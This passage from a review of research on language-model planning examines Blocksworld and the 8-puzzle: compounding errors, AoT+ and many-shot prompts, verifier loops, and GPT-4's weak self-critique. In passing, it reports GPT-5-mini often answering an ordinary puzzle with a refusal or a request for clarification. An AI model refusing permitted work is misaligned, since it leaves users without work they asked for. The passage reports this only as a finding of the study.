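One objection is that a model could know the procedure but make occasional slips, which would spoil longer plans more often because a plan is valid only if every action is right. If a model gets each action right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all t actions right with probability p^t. At 98% per action, that is about 72% for 16 actions and 45% for 40.

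| Accuracy per action | 5 blocks (8 actions) | 9 blocks (16 actions) | 21 blocks (40 actions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 13% |
| 98% | 85% | 72% | 45% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 96% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success s:

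H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 34 steps without an error. At 99%, it has the same chance of completing about 69, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. A model that fails on tall stacks may therefore be only slightly less reliable per step than one that succeeds, and the failure alone doesn't show that it lacks the method.

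The two explanations make different predictions. If slips add up, accuracy should fall smoothly with the number of actions, regardless of the height of the example stacks. A model that gets 90% of eight-action plans right should get about 81% of 16-action plans and 66% of 32-action plans right. If the model is imitating the examples, accuracy should start to fall near the height of the example stacks, and that point should move up when the prompt shows taller stacks. A decline beyond the height of the examples fits both explanations. Comparing prompts that differ only in the height of their example stacks would directly test which is right.

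### Coin flips, last letters and arithmetic

Stechly and colleagues also built extendable versions of the kinds of toy task that had made chain-of-thought prompting look promising. In the coin-flip task they could add people who do or don't flip the coin, and in the last-letter task they could add words, where Wei and colleagues had stopped at four. The third task was to evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length made of one-digit numbers. A model only has to remember heads or tails in the first task, but it has to build up a growing string in the second and keep rewriting an expression until one number is left in the third. The researchers found failures similar to those in Blocksworld, so the trouble with larger problems was not limited to Blocksworld.

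They also used the arithmetic task to test the accumulating-error account, by asking the models to do each of the individual calculations that make up the long expressions separately. There are 118 additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions in which both numbers and the result are whole numbers from 1 to 9. The models got all 118 right but still failed on long expressions. The argument is that if each step is perfect, no errors can accumulate, so something else must be wrong.

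This clever test doesn't settle the matter, partly because 118 correct answers can't show that a model's error rate is zero. A model that is right 98% of the time would have about a 9% chance of a perfect score on 118 independent questions. At 99%, the chance is about 31%, and the model would still fail on half of all 69-step calculations. The test does rule out high error rates. A model with 99% accuracy should solve about 90% of expressions with ten operations, so if accuracy collapses at around that length, random arithmetic errors can't be the cause.

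The 118 questions also test only one part of each step, the calculation. A model evaluating a long expression must first find a pair of numbers that it may combine, and afterwards copy the rest of the expression correctly. Errors in choosing and copying could add up in the same way, but a test of single calculations would not detect them. Similarly, checking that a model knows how to put one block on another in Blocksworld would not show whether it will pick the right block on the fifteenth move.

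### Why a perfect single step can mislead

Later experiments suggest that generalizing from single steps to long tasks is even riskier. Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that required no planning, because the researchers supplied both the plan and the knowledge needed to carry it out. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of a set of five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

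The five largest of the seven models in the main test were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per step would produce that failure rate, but Qwen3-32B scored well above that on the first step, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The models in this test had to answer without writing out their reasoning, but the paper reports the same pattern with chain-of-thought prompts.

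To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on the first turn, so the length of the text alone reduced accuracy, though only slightly for the largest models. When they inserted wrong answers into the history, accuracy dropped further, and larger models were no less affected. They call this second effect self-conditioning and did not find it in the Qwen3 reasoning models they tested.

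Only part of this applies to Blocksworld. VAL rejects a plan at its first impossible action, so any mistakes that follow from that one don't affect the result. The result depends on how reliable the model is while everything so far is correct, and the relevant effect there is the length of the text. But self-conditioning could still matter when a model writes out the state between actions, because it can make a mistake in the description several moves before any action fails.

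A small experiment from October 2026 shows how such a mistake can persist. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B process up to 400 records one at a time. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and recognize whether it had seen the record's code before. In one test, Serval secretly raised the counter in the model's earlier answer by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each message included a reminder of the true value, the counter was right again within two steps.

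The same experiment shows that accuracy per step can vary with the task and over the course of a run, so a single number can be misleading. Without interference, the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Recognizing old codes was harder, and the error rate rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. At the first rate, a stretch of 200 steps would be free of errors about 68% of the time, and at the second about 11%. Part of the rise came from codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 records earlier, which could only happen late in a run. Serval also points out that a constant error rate and a rising one both produce a falling curve of successful runs. A graph of valid plans against stack height therefore cannot distinguish between them unless the data are good enough to show the exact shape of the fall.

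The rates come from one small model on an artificial task and shouldn't be applied to GPT-4. But the difference between repeating the latest number and looking far back in the text may well matter in Blocksworld. A model that writes the full state after every action can check the next move's preconditions against the line above. If it writes only the actions, it has to work out the current state from the starting position and all the actions so far.

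*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents a calculation of 196 dependent tool calls as evidence against the pessimistic reading of the p^t formula, that long chains of steps are hopeless. To complete a chain of that length half the time, a system needs about 99.65% accuracy per step. However, the setup used repeated answers to make the individual calculations more reliable, which is help that GPT-4 did not have in Blocksworld.

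### Taking a vote

In their appendix, Stechly and colleagues report another check on the accumulating-error account. They used self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer counts. With the stacking prompt and self-consistency, GPT-4 Turbo reached 24.5% and Claude 3 Opus 26.4%. Claude had scored 24.5% without voting, so its gain was well within chance.

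If the models' mistakes were independent slips, voting should have helped more than that. A table-to-stack problem has only one plan without wasted actions. Random slips can happen at any point and take many forms, so the wrong plans would rarely match. For example, a model with 98% accuracy per action would solve a 40-action problem in 45% of single attempts. In five attempts, it would produce the right plan at least twice about 74% of the time, and that plan would then usually win the vote.

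The small gain therefore suggests that Claude often repeated the same mistake, or made so many on the taller stacks that the right plan almost never appeared. *LEAD* (2026) describes the first possibility in other long puzzles. A model that is consistently wrong about even one step can't complete the task, even with majority voting and high reliability on the other steps. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that voting only slightly increased the length of the tasks their models could complete.

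The voting result seems to deserve more weight here than the 118 calculations, because voting tests whole plans under the same prompt. The result counts against the simplest version of the accumulating-error account, in which independent slips occur at a constant rate. It doesn't show that the models had learned no procedure, because a model could have the right general method and repeatedly go wrong at one point, such as when reading the order of a tall stack from a long list of goal facts.

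### How far the result reaches

All three models date from 2023 and 2024, and none had the training in long reasoning that became common afterwards. The experiment gives good evidence that chain-of-thought prompts don extend to taller stacks for these models, but models trained differently could respond differently. Valmeekam and colleagues later gave OpenAI's o1 longer Blocksworld problems.

The prompts are a more serious limitation, because each of the five is only one handwritten version of many that could demonstrate the same method. The universal and stacking prompts differ in their wording and the details of their examples as well as in how narrow they are. Any of these differences could explain why Claude did better with the universal prompt and GPT-4 did slightly better with the stacking one. Testing several versions of each prompt would have made the comparison much stronger. Later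 papers from other groups, including *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, reported larger gains with prompts of a different design.

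## 2024 and 2025: prompts that did raise scores

The worked examples in the May 2024 test went straight to the goal. Researchers at Virginia Tech instead showed models examples of a search that included wrong turns. One of their prompts raised GPT-4's score on ordinary Blocksworld problems from 35% to 82%. GPT-4 answered each problem once, and no outside program checked its work. This is the strongest evidence against the view that prompts can't help plain models plan.

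*Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2023) put a complete search into the solved examples so that the model would carry out its own search in one request or a few. Existing ways of exploring several options took many requests because they had to stop the model, change its text and start it again. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* presents AoT+, a version for planning problems.

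### A search with the states written out

In the three-block problem from the first section, C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. In the AoT+ style, a solution could look like this:

```
1. Pick up B and stack B on C: B on C on A on table.
   A has to end up on top, but it is at the bottom.
Backtracking to the start.
2. Unstack C from A and put down C: A, B and C on table.
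2.1. Pick up A and stack A on B: A on B on table, C on table.
   B has to go on C, but A is in the way.
Backtracking to 2.
2.2. Pick up B and stack B on C: B on C on table, A on table.
2.2.1. Pick up A and stack A on B: A on B on C on table.
   Goal reached.
Plan: (unstack C A) (put-down C) (pick-up B)
      (stack B C) (pick-up A) (stack A B)
```

Each numbered line gives one block move, followed by the resulting state. The number 2.2 marks the second option tried after the second opening move. The final plan leaves out the abandoned moves.

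The original Algorithm-of-Thoughts (AoT) examples did not restate the positions of the blocks. A model that went back to an earlier point had to work out from its list of actions where every block had been. In one printed failure, the model returned to the starting state and then tried to unstack E from B, although E had been on B only in the branch it had just abandoned. When the text includes the states, the model can copy the right one.

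AoT+ also changes how researchers make the examples. The 2023 examples contained a person's intuitions about which option to try next. For AoT+, the researchers built each example from one successful attempt and four failed ones, switching between them at random and always ending with the successful steps, so people no longer have to write the thoughts by hand.

### Where the gain came from

The paper tested nine models on Blocksworld and Logistics. The figures are percentages of valid plans.

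| Model | Blocksworld, chain of thought | Blocksworld, AoT | Blocksworld, AoT+ | Logistics, chain of thought | Logistics, AoT+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 35 | 45 | 82 | 14 | 80 |
| Claude | 43 | 66 | 82 | 27 | 53 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 25 | 35 | 77 | 5 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 43 | 73 | 16 | 70 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6 | 17 | 52 | 7 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 | 25 | 46 | 16 | 57 |
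| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16 | 23 | 39 | 7 | 24 |
| Gemini 1.5 8B | 8 | 8 | 27 | 6 | 19 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 14 |

The chain-of-thought column is a poor baseline for some of these models. LLaMA 3.1 405B scores 25% in it, but Valmeekam and colleagues measured 62.6% for the same model with no example. Compared with the 62.6% score, AoT+ adds about 14 points instead of 52. GPT-4's 35% agrees with the earlier tests, so its gain looks reliable.

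GPT-4's chain-of-thought answers averaged only 67 tokens (words or pieces of words), hardly more than a list of actions needs, while its AoT+ answers averaged 313. The comparison is therefore partly about how much GPT-4 wrote before giving the plan, so it can't show that backtracking is better than reasoning step by step without it.

On Blocksworld, GPT-4 scored 45% with the original AoT prompt, 44% when random traces replaced the human intuitions, and 84% when the prompt kept the intuitions and added the restated states. Nearly all of the gain over the original method came from writing down the states. The random traces mainly made the examples easier to produce.

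GPT-4 may have needed a prompt that showed both the state around every action and how to choose an action. The annotated prompt of 2023 listed the states but didn't show how to choose, and GPT-4 scored 35.6% with it. The original AoT showed something about choosing but left out the states. This explanation is a guess, because the prompts also differ in wording and in the number of examples. It fits a result from *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, where chain of thought mainly made more plans executable and added only a little to the share that reached the goal.

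A separate test supports the view that the states matter. The researchers picked 200 Logistics problems on which LLaMA 3.1 70B had written more than 20 actions with both methods. At each depth, they sampled 20 of the states the model had assumed and compared them with the states its actions would have produced. The model made far fewer errors with AoT+.

Searching in text produces long answers, so the next step was to train models to shorten them. Sel (2025), in *LLMs Can Reason Faster Only if We Let Them*, combined fine-tuning on AoT-style plans with a reward for short, valid solutions. This cut solution length by up to 80% compared with AoT, with no loss of accuracy.

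### What the Blocksworld prompt contains

The printed AoT+ prompt for Blocksworld does not look random, because a person has clearly written hints into its six solved problems. One example begins with the observation that all four blocks must form a single stack with C at the bottom, so D goes on first, then B, then A. Several include a reminder that, now that all the blocks are on the table, the solver only has to follow the initial plan.

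Five of the six examples follow the universal algorithm from the May 2024 test. The sixth takes a two-action shortcut. Only two examples backtrack, both because an action isn't allowed (for instance, the solver tries to stack D on C while B is on C). Unlike the three-block trace above, neither backtracks after several legal but unhelpful moves.

GPT-4 received a complete method for the domain, six demonstrations in plain words, and a reminder of the state every couple of actions. PlanBench's test problems were also about the same size as the demonstrations, with three to five blocks compared to four in each demonstration.

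The Logistics prompt also supplies a method. Its examples first sort the packages into those that must change cities and those that need only a truck, then deliver them one at a time. One example is 28 actions long. A solver that follows this routine never has to search, but it must keep track of every truck and aeroplane.

*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* also claims that GPT-4 and Claude beat people at Blocksworld, 82% to 78%. The human figure comes from the 2022 test of 50 people, too few to show a real difference between the two scores. The participants also had one practice problem, while the models had six examples with hints.

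The paper gives no scores for Mystery Blocksworld or any other obfuscated domain. This is a serious gap because earlier gains on ordinary Blocksworld hardly carried over to Mystery Blocksworld.

### Dozens or hundreds of solved problems

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind put up to several hundred examples in one prompt, each containing only a problem and a finished plan, with no explanation. People supplied no hints about how to solve the problems. All the knowledge in the prompt came from the classical planner Fast Downward, which produced the plans and could already solve the test problems.

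The effect of adding examples depended on the model and the domain. On Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 35% with one example to 48% with 40, then levelled off or got worse. GPT-4 Turbo started near zero and needed 200 examples to reach 43%. In Logistics, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 43% with one example in PDDL and kept improving as the prompt grew, while GPT-4 Turbo and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got slightly worse. All the models improved in Mini-Grid, where a robot navigates rooms containing keys of various shapes, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 77% with 400 examples.

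Some of this gain probably comes from format. On PlanBench's own problems, with English prompts and one example, GPT-4 Turbo solved 49% of the three-block problems and 23% of the five-block ones, so an inability to plan can't fully explain its near-zero starting score on the new set. Gemini 1.5 Pro's results improved when the researchers replaced the words "My plan is as follows" with a request for the plan as plain text without formatting. It solved 18.4% of PlanBench's four-block problems in English and 36.4% in PDDL. The researchers concluded that prompts with one example need careful wording and that wording matters less in prompts with many examples.

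Format can't explain everything, because the experiment also tested whether the gain carried over to larger problems. These are Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores on Blocksworld:

| Examples in the prompt | Tested on 3–7 blocks | Tested on 8–9 blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 example with 3–7 blocks | 40.0% | 25.6% |
| 70 examples with 3–7 blocks | 46.3% | 36.3% |
| 1 example with 8–9 blocks | 39.0% | 20.3% |
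| 70 examples with 8–9 blocks | 38.3% | 18.4% |

Increasing the number of small examples from one to 70 raised scores by 6.3 points on problems of the same size and 10.7 points on larger ones. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 300 problems, in which case chance alone would produce the larger gain about once in 200 times. In this case the benefit did extend to problems larger than the examples.

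The last two rows bear on the question that the May 2024 test left open. On larger problems, 70 small examples gave twice the accuracy of 70 large ones. This is hard to explain as simple imitation, because a model that only imitated its examples should have done better with the large ones. It isn't a perfect test, since it varies the number of blocks and not strictly the height of the stacks, and a prompt with 70 large problems is also longer.

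The Logistics results are much less encouraging. Increasing the number of examples from one to 30, all with one or two packages, raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 35.3% to 56.4% on problems of that size. On problems with three to five packages, accuracy rose from 9.0% to 11.3%, which could easily be chance. Larger problems need longer plans, so mistakes may add up and hide some improvement in method.

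Bohnet and colleagues cite the May 2024 paper and present their results as positive evidence on generalization. They distinguish generalization to new problems, to renamed actions and objects, and to new domains, and say they studied only the first. Their experiments therefore don't address the Arizona State group's retrieval account, which is mostly about names.

Training on such plans worked far better than showing them in a prompt. Gemini 1.0 S, a smaller model, scored 12.4% on problems with three to seven blocks when its prompt included 70 examples. After fine-tuning on problems of that size, it scored 96.3% on the same range and 81.6% on problems with eight or nine blocks. It scored 34.2% on problems with eight to 20 blocks.

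### The 8-puzzle

Blocksworld has an easy general method that a prompt writer can demonstrate. A general method is harder to demonstrate for the 8-puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three grid with one empty space. The solver slides tiles into the space until the numbers are in order. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions, and the hardest need 31 moves.

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 random boards to four models without access to code. GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, so Llama 3.1 8B was the only plain model tested. The first of three prompts gave only the rules and asked for just the moves. The chain-of-thought prompt added three solved boards, with the board shown after every move. The AoT prompt used the same three boards and showed a search guided by Manhattan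 distance, which counts how many squares each tile is from its proper place.

GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the boards with the rules alone, 22% with chain of thought and 30% with AoT. AoT solved 11 more boards than the rules alone, a difference that would happen by chance about one time in a hundred. It solved only four more than chain of thought, which could well be luck. The three examples took three, five and six moves, and most of the test boards needed many more, so the examples helped GPT-5-Thinking with problems much longer than the ones they showed.

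The other models did not benefit. GPT-5-mini started at 8% and did worse with both kinds of example, often producing a refusal or a request for clarification instead of an answer. Llama solved nothing with any prompt. The study also reports that the examples made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, but this rests on one board, which Gemini solved with the rules alone and not with the examples. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the value of a prompt depends on the model. That seems right, though most of the comparisons rest on tiny numbers.

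Models also got up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid position. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% with the AoT prompt when each message described the model's previous error and gave the length of the shortest solution. That length comes from an exact search program that has already solved the board. Each solved board took about 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens on average.

In a final test, the models received a list of legal moves and chose one move at a time, for at most 50 moves. No model solved any board. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time, which ended the run. The study treats this as a failure to plan even when the model doesn't have to track the state. However, each request gave the model only the current board, the legal moves and its previous move. It had no record of older positions and no way to carry a plan from one request to the next, so the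 failures may be due more to the lack of memory than to poor planning.

Some researchers ask the model to describe the problem in PDDL and have a classical planner find the plan. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* found that chain of thought gave mixed results on this task as well. A demonstrated search would be irrelevant here because the planner does the searching.

### Who does the planning?

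The objection that Stechly and colleagues raised in May 2024 applies almost unchanged to AoT+, because writing its Blocksworld prompt requires already knowing a method that solves every problem. On this view, the person who wrote the prompt did the planning, and GPT-4 carried out the instructions and failed 18% of the time. A similar objection applies to many-example prompting, because someone needs a working planner to make the examples.

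The prompt designers concede part of this in their title. They argue that the models have a latent ability to plan and that the right examples bring it out. Their best evidence is the random traces. If these work as well as traces based on human intuitions, the intuitions can't be what makes the prompts work. They can also point out that the same approach raised scores in Logistics, where problems are solved quite differently.

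The argument from random traces would be stronger if the printed Blocksworld prompt used them, but that prompt contains the hints that are supposed to be unnecessary. Even a random trace ends with the steps of a correct solution, so the model still has something to copy.

However, supplying a method isn't obviously cheating. A practice problem helped the human participants, and no one would say the experimenters did their planning for them. In the May 2024 test, the universal algorithm brought little gain on general Blocksworld problems, but GPT-4's 82% shows that it can follow such a method on small problems of this kind if it keeps writing down the state. This weakens the claim that plain models can't pick up a procedure from examples, but not the claim that a person has to supply the procedure.

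Two simple experiments would help determine how much GPT-4 learned from the AoT+ prompt. One is to rename every action and fact in the six examples and test the model on Mystery Blocksworld. The renamed examples would present the method just as completely, so a model that follows it should score almost as well. The other is to keep the four-block examples and test on 10 or 20 blocks.

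## 2023 to 2025: self-critique and external verifiers

Researchers can let a model propose plans repeatedly and have a program check each one, instead of improving the prompt. With this help, GPT-4 solved most of the Blocksworld problems it had failed on its first try. It gained much less when the names in the problems were disguised, or when it had to check the plans itself.

### One problem, several rounds

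The loop starts with an ordinary prompt. The model proposes a plan, software translates it into PDDL, and VAL checks it. If the plan is valid, the loop stops. Otherwise the software turns VAL's finding into a short message, adds it to the earlier text and prompts the model for a new plan. Most of these experiments cap the loop at 15 rounds.

On the three-block problem from the first section, where C starts on A and the goal is A on B on C, a run might go like this:

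| Round | Proposed plan | VAL's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | unstack C from A, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B | Action 2 fails because the hand is not empty |
| 2 | unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C | Every action applies, but A is not on B |
| 3 | unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B | Valid |

VAL reports either the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions, or the goals that the plan misses. It never suggests a better plan, whereas a person who keeps correcting a model may end up doing the planning. Researchers compare that risk to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

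### LLM-Modulo

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) generalized this loop. In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes plans and a set of "critics" evaluates them. Hard critics such as VAL check correctness. Soft critics, which may themselves be language models, assess things like style or a user's preferences. A controller combines the critics' feedback into the next prompt, and the system releases a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

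The design is sound, meaning it never outputs an invalid plan, only if the critics work from a correct description of the domain. If a PDDL file wrongly let the hand hold two blocks, VAL would approve plans that the real hand could not carry out. LLM-Modulo therefore has experts check the description once for each domain, with a language model helping to draft it.

The design is not complete, because the model may never propose a valid plan, in which case the loop reaches its limit and returns nothing. A classical planner that searches systematically will find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory.

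Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can solve. They intend LLM-Modulo mainly for problems that are hard to state in PDDL. One of their two case studies uses a travel-planning benchmark on which GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.7% with the best existing prompts. Up to ten rounds of criticism raised scores about sixfold, which would still put that model at only about 4%. Later experiments used reasoning models such as o1 in the same kind of loop, and others gave newer models direct access to planning tools.

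### GPT-4 with VAL

The other case study came from the 2023 classical planning experiments in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. GPT-4 received up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL on 50 problems in each domain.

| Domain | Problems solved | Average rounds of feedback when solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 |

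GPT-4 had already failed all of these problems with a one-shot prompt, so the 82% is not comparable with its 34% on the full test set. Kambhampati and colleagues later wrote that performance "improves to 82%", which omits this detail and understates the result. If GPT-4 solves 34% of all problems on the first try and then 82% of the rest, it solves about 88% in total. The same calculation gives about 74% for Logistics and 14% for Mystery Blocksworld.

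A separate experiment supports the Blocksworld estimate. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 random problems without removing the easy ones. GPT-4 solved 40 alone and 88 with feedback from VAL. The 88% is slightly above the 82% that GPT-4 reached with the AoT+ prompt and no verifier.

### Letting a planner repair the draft

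A classical planner can also take over from the model after a single draft. The February 2023 version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* reported that the planner LPG repaired model-written plans "with relative ease". As described earlier, GPT-4's drafts nearly halved LPG's search on ordinary Blocksworld but didn't help on Mystery Blocksworld.

The final version of the study also tested Logistics and compared GPT-4's drafts with random plans of the same length. In Logistics, LPG needed an average of 51 search steps when it started from GPT-4's draft, 78 with no starting plan and 144 from a random plan. Starting from a random plan made the search longer than starting without one, so the content of GPT-4's drafts must have helped. On Blocksworld, LPG's finished plan differed from the draft by about four edits on average.

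Every repaired plan was valid because of LPG, which could also solve these problems without a draft from GPT-4. Its plans were shorter when it did (an average of 8.5 actions instead of 10.8 on Blocksworld). The Logistics average covers only the 179 problems that LPG could solve in fewer than 550 steps. Saving a few dozen search steps is unlikely to justify asking GPT-4 for a draft.

In one study, 48 participants saw GPT-4's suggested plan for a Blocksworld problem and 49 did not. The study found no significant difference between the groups in accuracy, time or mental effort. Three people accepted a wrong suggestion, and two of them submitted it as their answer.

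### How far guessing alone goes

The loop gives the model more attempts as well as feedback, and more attempts would help even without any feedback. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one valid plan is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a sound verifier, the system succeeds if at least one attempt is valid, because the verifier rejects every invalid plan and accepts the first valid one. If each attempt independently has probability p of being valid, then at p = 0.35, roughly GPT-4's score on ordinary Blocksworld, the chance of success within 15 attempts is 99.8%. At p = 0.01 it is only 14%, and reaching 50% takes 69 attempts.

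Real results fall well short of what the formula predicts. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) sent GPT-4 the same prompt up to 15 or 25 times until a verifier accepted an answer, with the temperature set to 1 so that the answers would vary. Besides the two Blocksworld sets, they used the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24) and graph colouring (colouring a network so that no linked points share a colour), with 100 problems in each set.

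| Problems | One attempt | 15 attempts, formula | 15 attempts, measured | 25 attempts, formula | 25 attempts, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 40% | over 99.9% | 68% | over 99.9% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 46% | 9% | 64% | 14% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% | 72% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 93% | 40% | 99% | 44% |

The formula columns assume that every problem in a set has the same p, which is clearly false. A score of 40% can mean a 40% chance on every problem, or certain success on 40% of the problems and no chance on the rest. In the second case, extra attempts don't help. Most sets are somewhere in between. Extra attempts are unnecessary on easy problems, which the model would have solved anyway, and barely help on the hardest ones.

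For example, suppose GPT-4 had a 57% chance of solving each of 70 Blocksworld problems and no chance of solving the other 30. It would solve 40 on average with one attempt per problem, and 70 with either 15 or 25. This is close to the measured 40, 68 and 72. The true distribution is surely less tidy, but a sizeable group of problems that GPT-4 almost never solves would explain why the curve flattens so early.

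On nearly all Mystery Blocksworld problems, GPT-4 seems to have almost no chance of proposing a correct plan. If it had even a 1% chance per attempt on each problem, 15 attempts should solve about 14 problems, but they solved only nine. Kambhampati and colleagues also explain the weak result this way, since VAL can't accept a plan that the model never proposes.

VAL's messages are also harder to use with disguised names. In one printed message, "succumb object a" is invalid because the action requires "pain object a" to be true. With the ordinary names, this would mean that the hand can't put down a block it isn't holding, and the solution would be fairly obvious. In the disguised version, the model has to search the rules for an action that produces "pain".

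### Do the error messages matter?

Stechly and colleagues varied how much feedback GPT-4 received from VAL after each failure, for up to 15 rounds. They compared this with fresh attempts and with self-consistency over 15 answers.

| Method | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 40% | 4% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 42% | 4% |
| 15 fresh attempts, checked by VAL | 68% | 9% |
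| Feedback only that the plan is wrong | 60% | 10% |
| Feedback with the first error | 87% | 8% |
| Feedback with every error | 83% | 6% |

GPT-4 produced at least one valid plan for 68 of the Blocksworld problems when given 15 attempts at each, but voting added almost nothing because the valid plan was often not the most common answer. The validator VAL can identify a valid plan even if it appears only once.

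Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of feedback makes very little difference, and that fresh attempts with a sound verifier keep most of the benefit. This fits the results on Mystery Blocksworld and graph colouring, but not on ordinary Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. If the runs were independent samples, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 times. Naming the first error also scored 19 points higher than 15 fresh attempts, a gap that chance would produce about once in 700 times.

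On ordinary Blocksworld, fresh attempts account for 28 of the 47 points gained, and error messages probably account for most of the rest. The earlier experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues found a smaller effect from error messages. GPT-4 scored 74% when told only that its plan was wrong and 86% when told the first error, but with 50 problems this difference could be due to chance.

The 82% on previously failed problems also suggests that the messages help. In the table above, fresh attempts solved 28 of the 60 failed problems (47%), raising the total solved from 40 to 68. Feedback with the first error solved 47 of the 60 (78%).

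Telling GPT-4 about every error worked no better than telling it about only the first. Later errors in a plan often follow from the first, so a full list may add little useful information. One practical advantage of fresh attempts is that the prompt stays short. In the feedback loop, the prompt grows every round because it includes all the earlier plans and messages.

### GPT-4 as its own verifier

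Many researchers hoped that a language model could check plans as well as generate them, since checking a plan is computationally much easier than finding one. The Arizona State group doubted that this difference would help a language model. They argued that if a model retrieves text that resembles the prompt, there is no reason to expect it to do better on the computationally easier task.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by replacing VAL with a second request to GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 the rules, the problem and the proposed plan, and asked whether the plan was valid and, if not, what was wrong with it. The loop stopped when GPT-4 approved the plan. This system solved 55 of 100 Blocksworld problems, compared with 40 for a single attempt and 88 with VAL.

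Self-critique raised the score on these problems by 15 points, although the paper's abstract says it appears to diminish performance. The paper notes that the gain may come from the extra attempts. The more serious problem is that GPT-4 approved 92 of the 100 final plans, including 38 invalid ones that a user would have had no way to tell from the valid ones.

GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, or 84%. This figure overstates how often it approves invalid plans in general, because the loop replaced every plan it rejected, so the final plans were mostly ones it had approved.

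Stechly and colleagues later tested GPT-4 as a verifier outside the self-critique loop, using 500 Blocksworld plans, some valid and some with deliberate errors. GPT-4 approved 64 of the 345 invalid plans (19%), though the detailed breakdown in the appendix adds up to only 49. Many of the invalid plans were random sequences of actions, which GPT-4 always rejected. It approved 17 of the 45 invalid plans it had written itself (38%).

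A 38% error rate in a single check is enough to explain the 84% in the loop. If a model keeps proposing invalid plans and wrongly approves each one with probability 0.38, the repeated-sampling formula gives about an 85% chance that it will approve one within four rounds. More rounds increase that chance, whereas with VAL they can only help.

With disguised names, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake, rejecting 100 of 103 valid Mystery Blocksworld plans. It approved only two of 397 invalid ones. Its accuracy was 79.6%, but a program that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%. In the full loop, self-critique reduced the Mystery score from 4% to zero because GPT-4 rejected the few valid plans it found.

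GPT-4 was better at rejecting invalid plans than at explaining what was wrong with them. Of 100 plans with an impossible action, it rejected 70 but correctly identified the failing action and its unmet preconditions in only eight. Of 40 such plans that it had generated itself, it rejected 25 and never explained the error correctly. The next attempt therefore usually started from an incorrect explanation of the error.

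On Blocksworld, asking GPT-4 to think step by step before its verdict reduced false approvals from 64 to 26 but raised false rejections from 24 to 37 out of 155 valid plans. The full loop's score hardly changed, going from 55% to 53%. On the Game of 24, where a check is a short calculation, step-by-step checking was right 98.8% of the time. It raised the loop's score from 3% to 32%, compared with 38% for the sound verifier.

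### A critique that follows every action

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind got much better results in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (December 2025). They also used one model to write plans and criticise them, with no outside verifier. They used plain models from October 2024, chiefly Gemini 1.5 Pro. The planning prompt was in PDDL and usually contained 16 solved problems.

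The critique prompt repeats the domain definition and asks the model to check the plan in writing, much as the plan validator VAL would. For every action, the model must look up the preconditions, verify that they hold, and write out the resulting state, without skipping any step. It then declares the plan correct, wrong or short of the goal.

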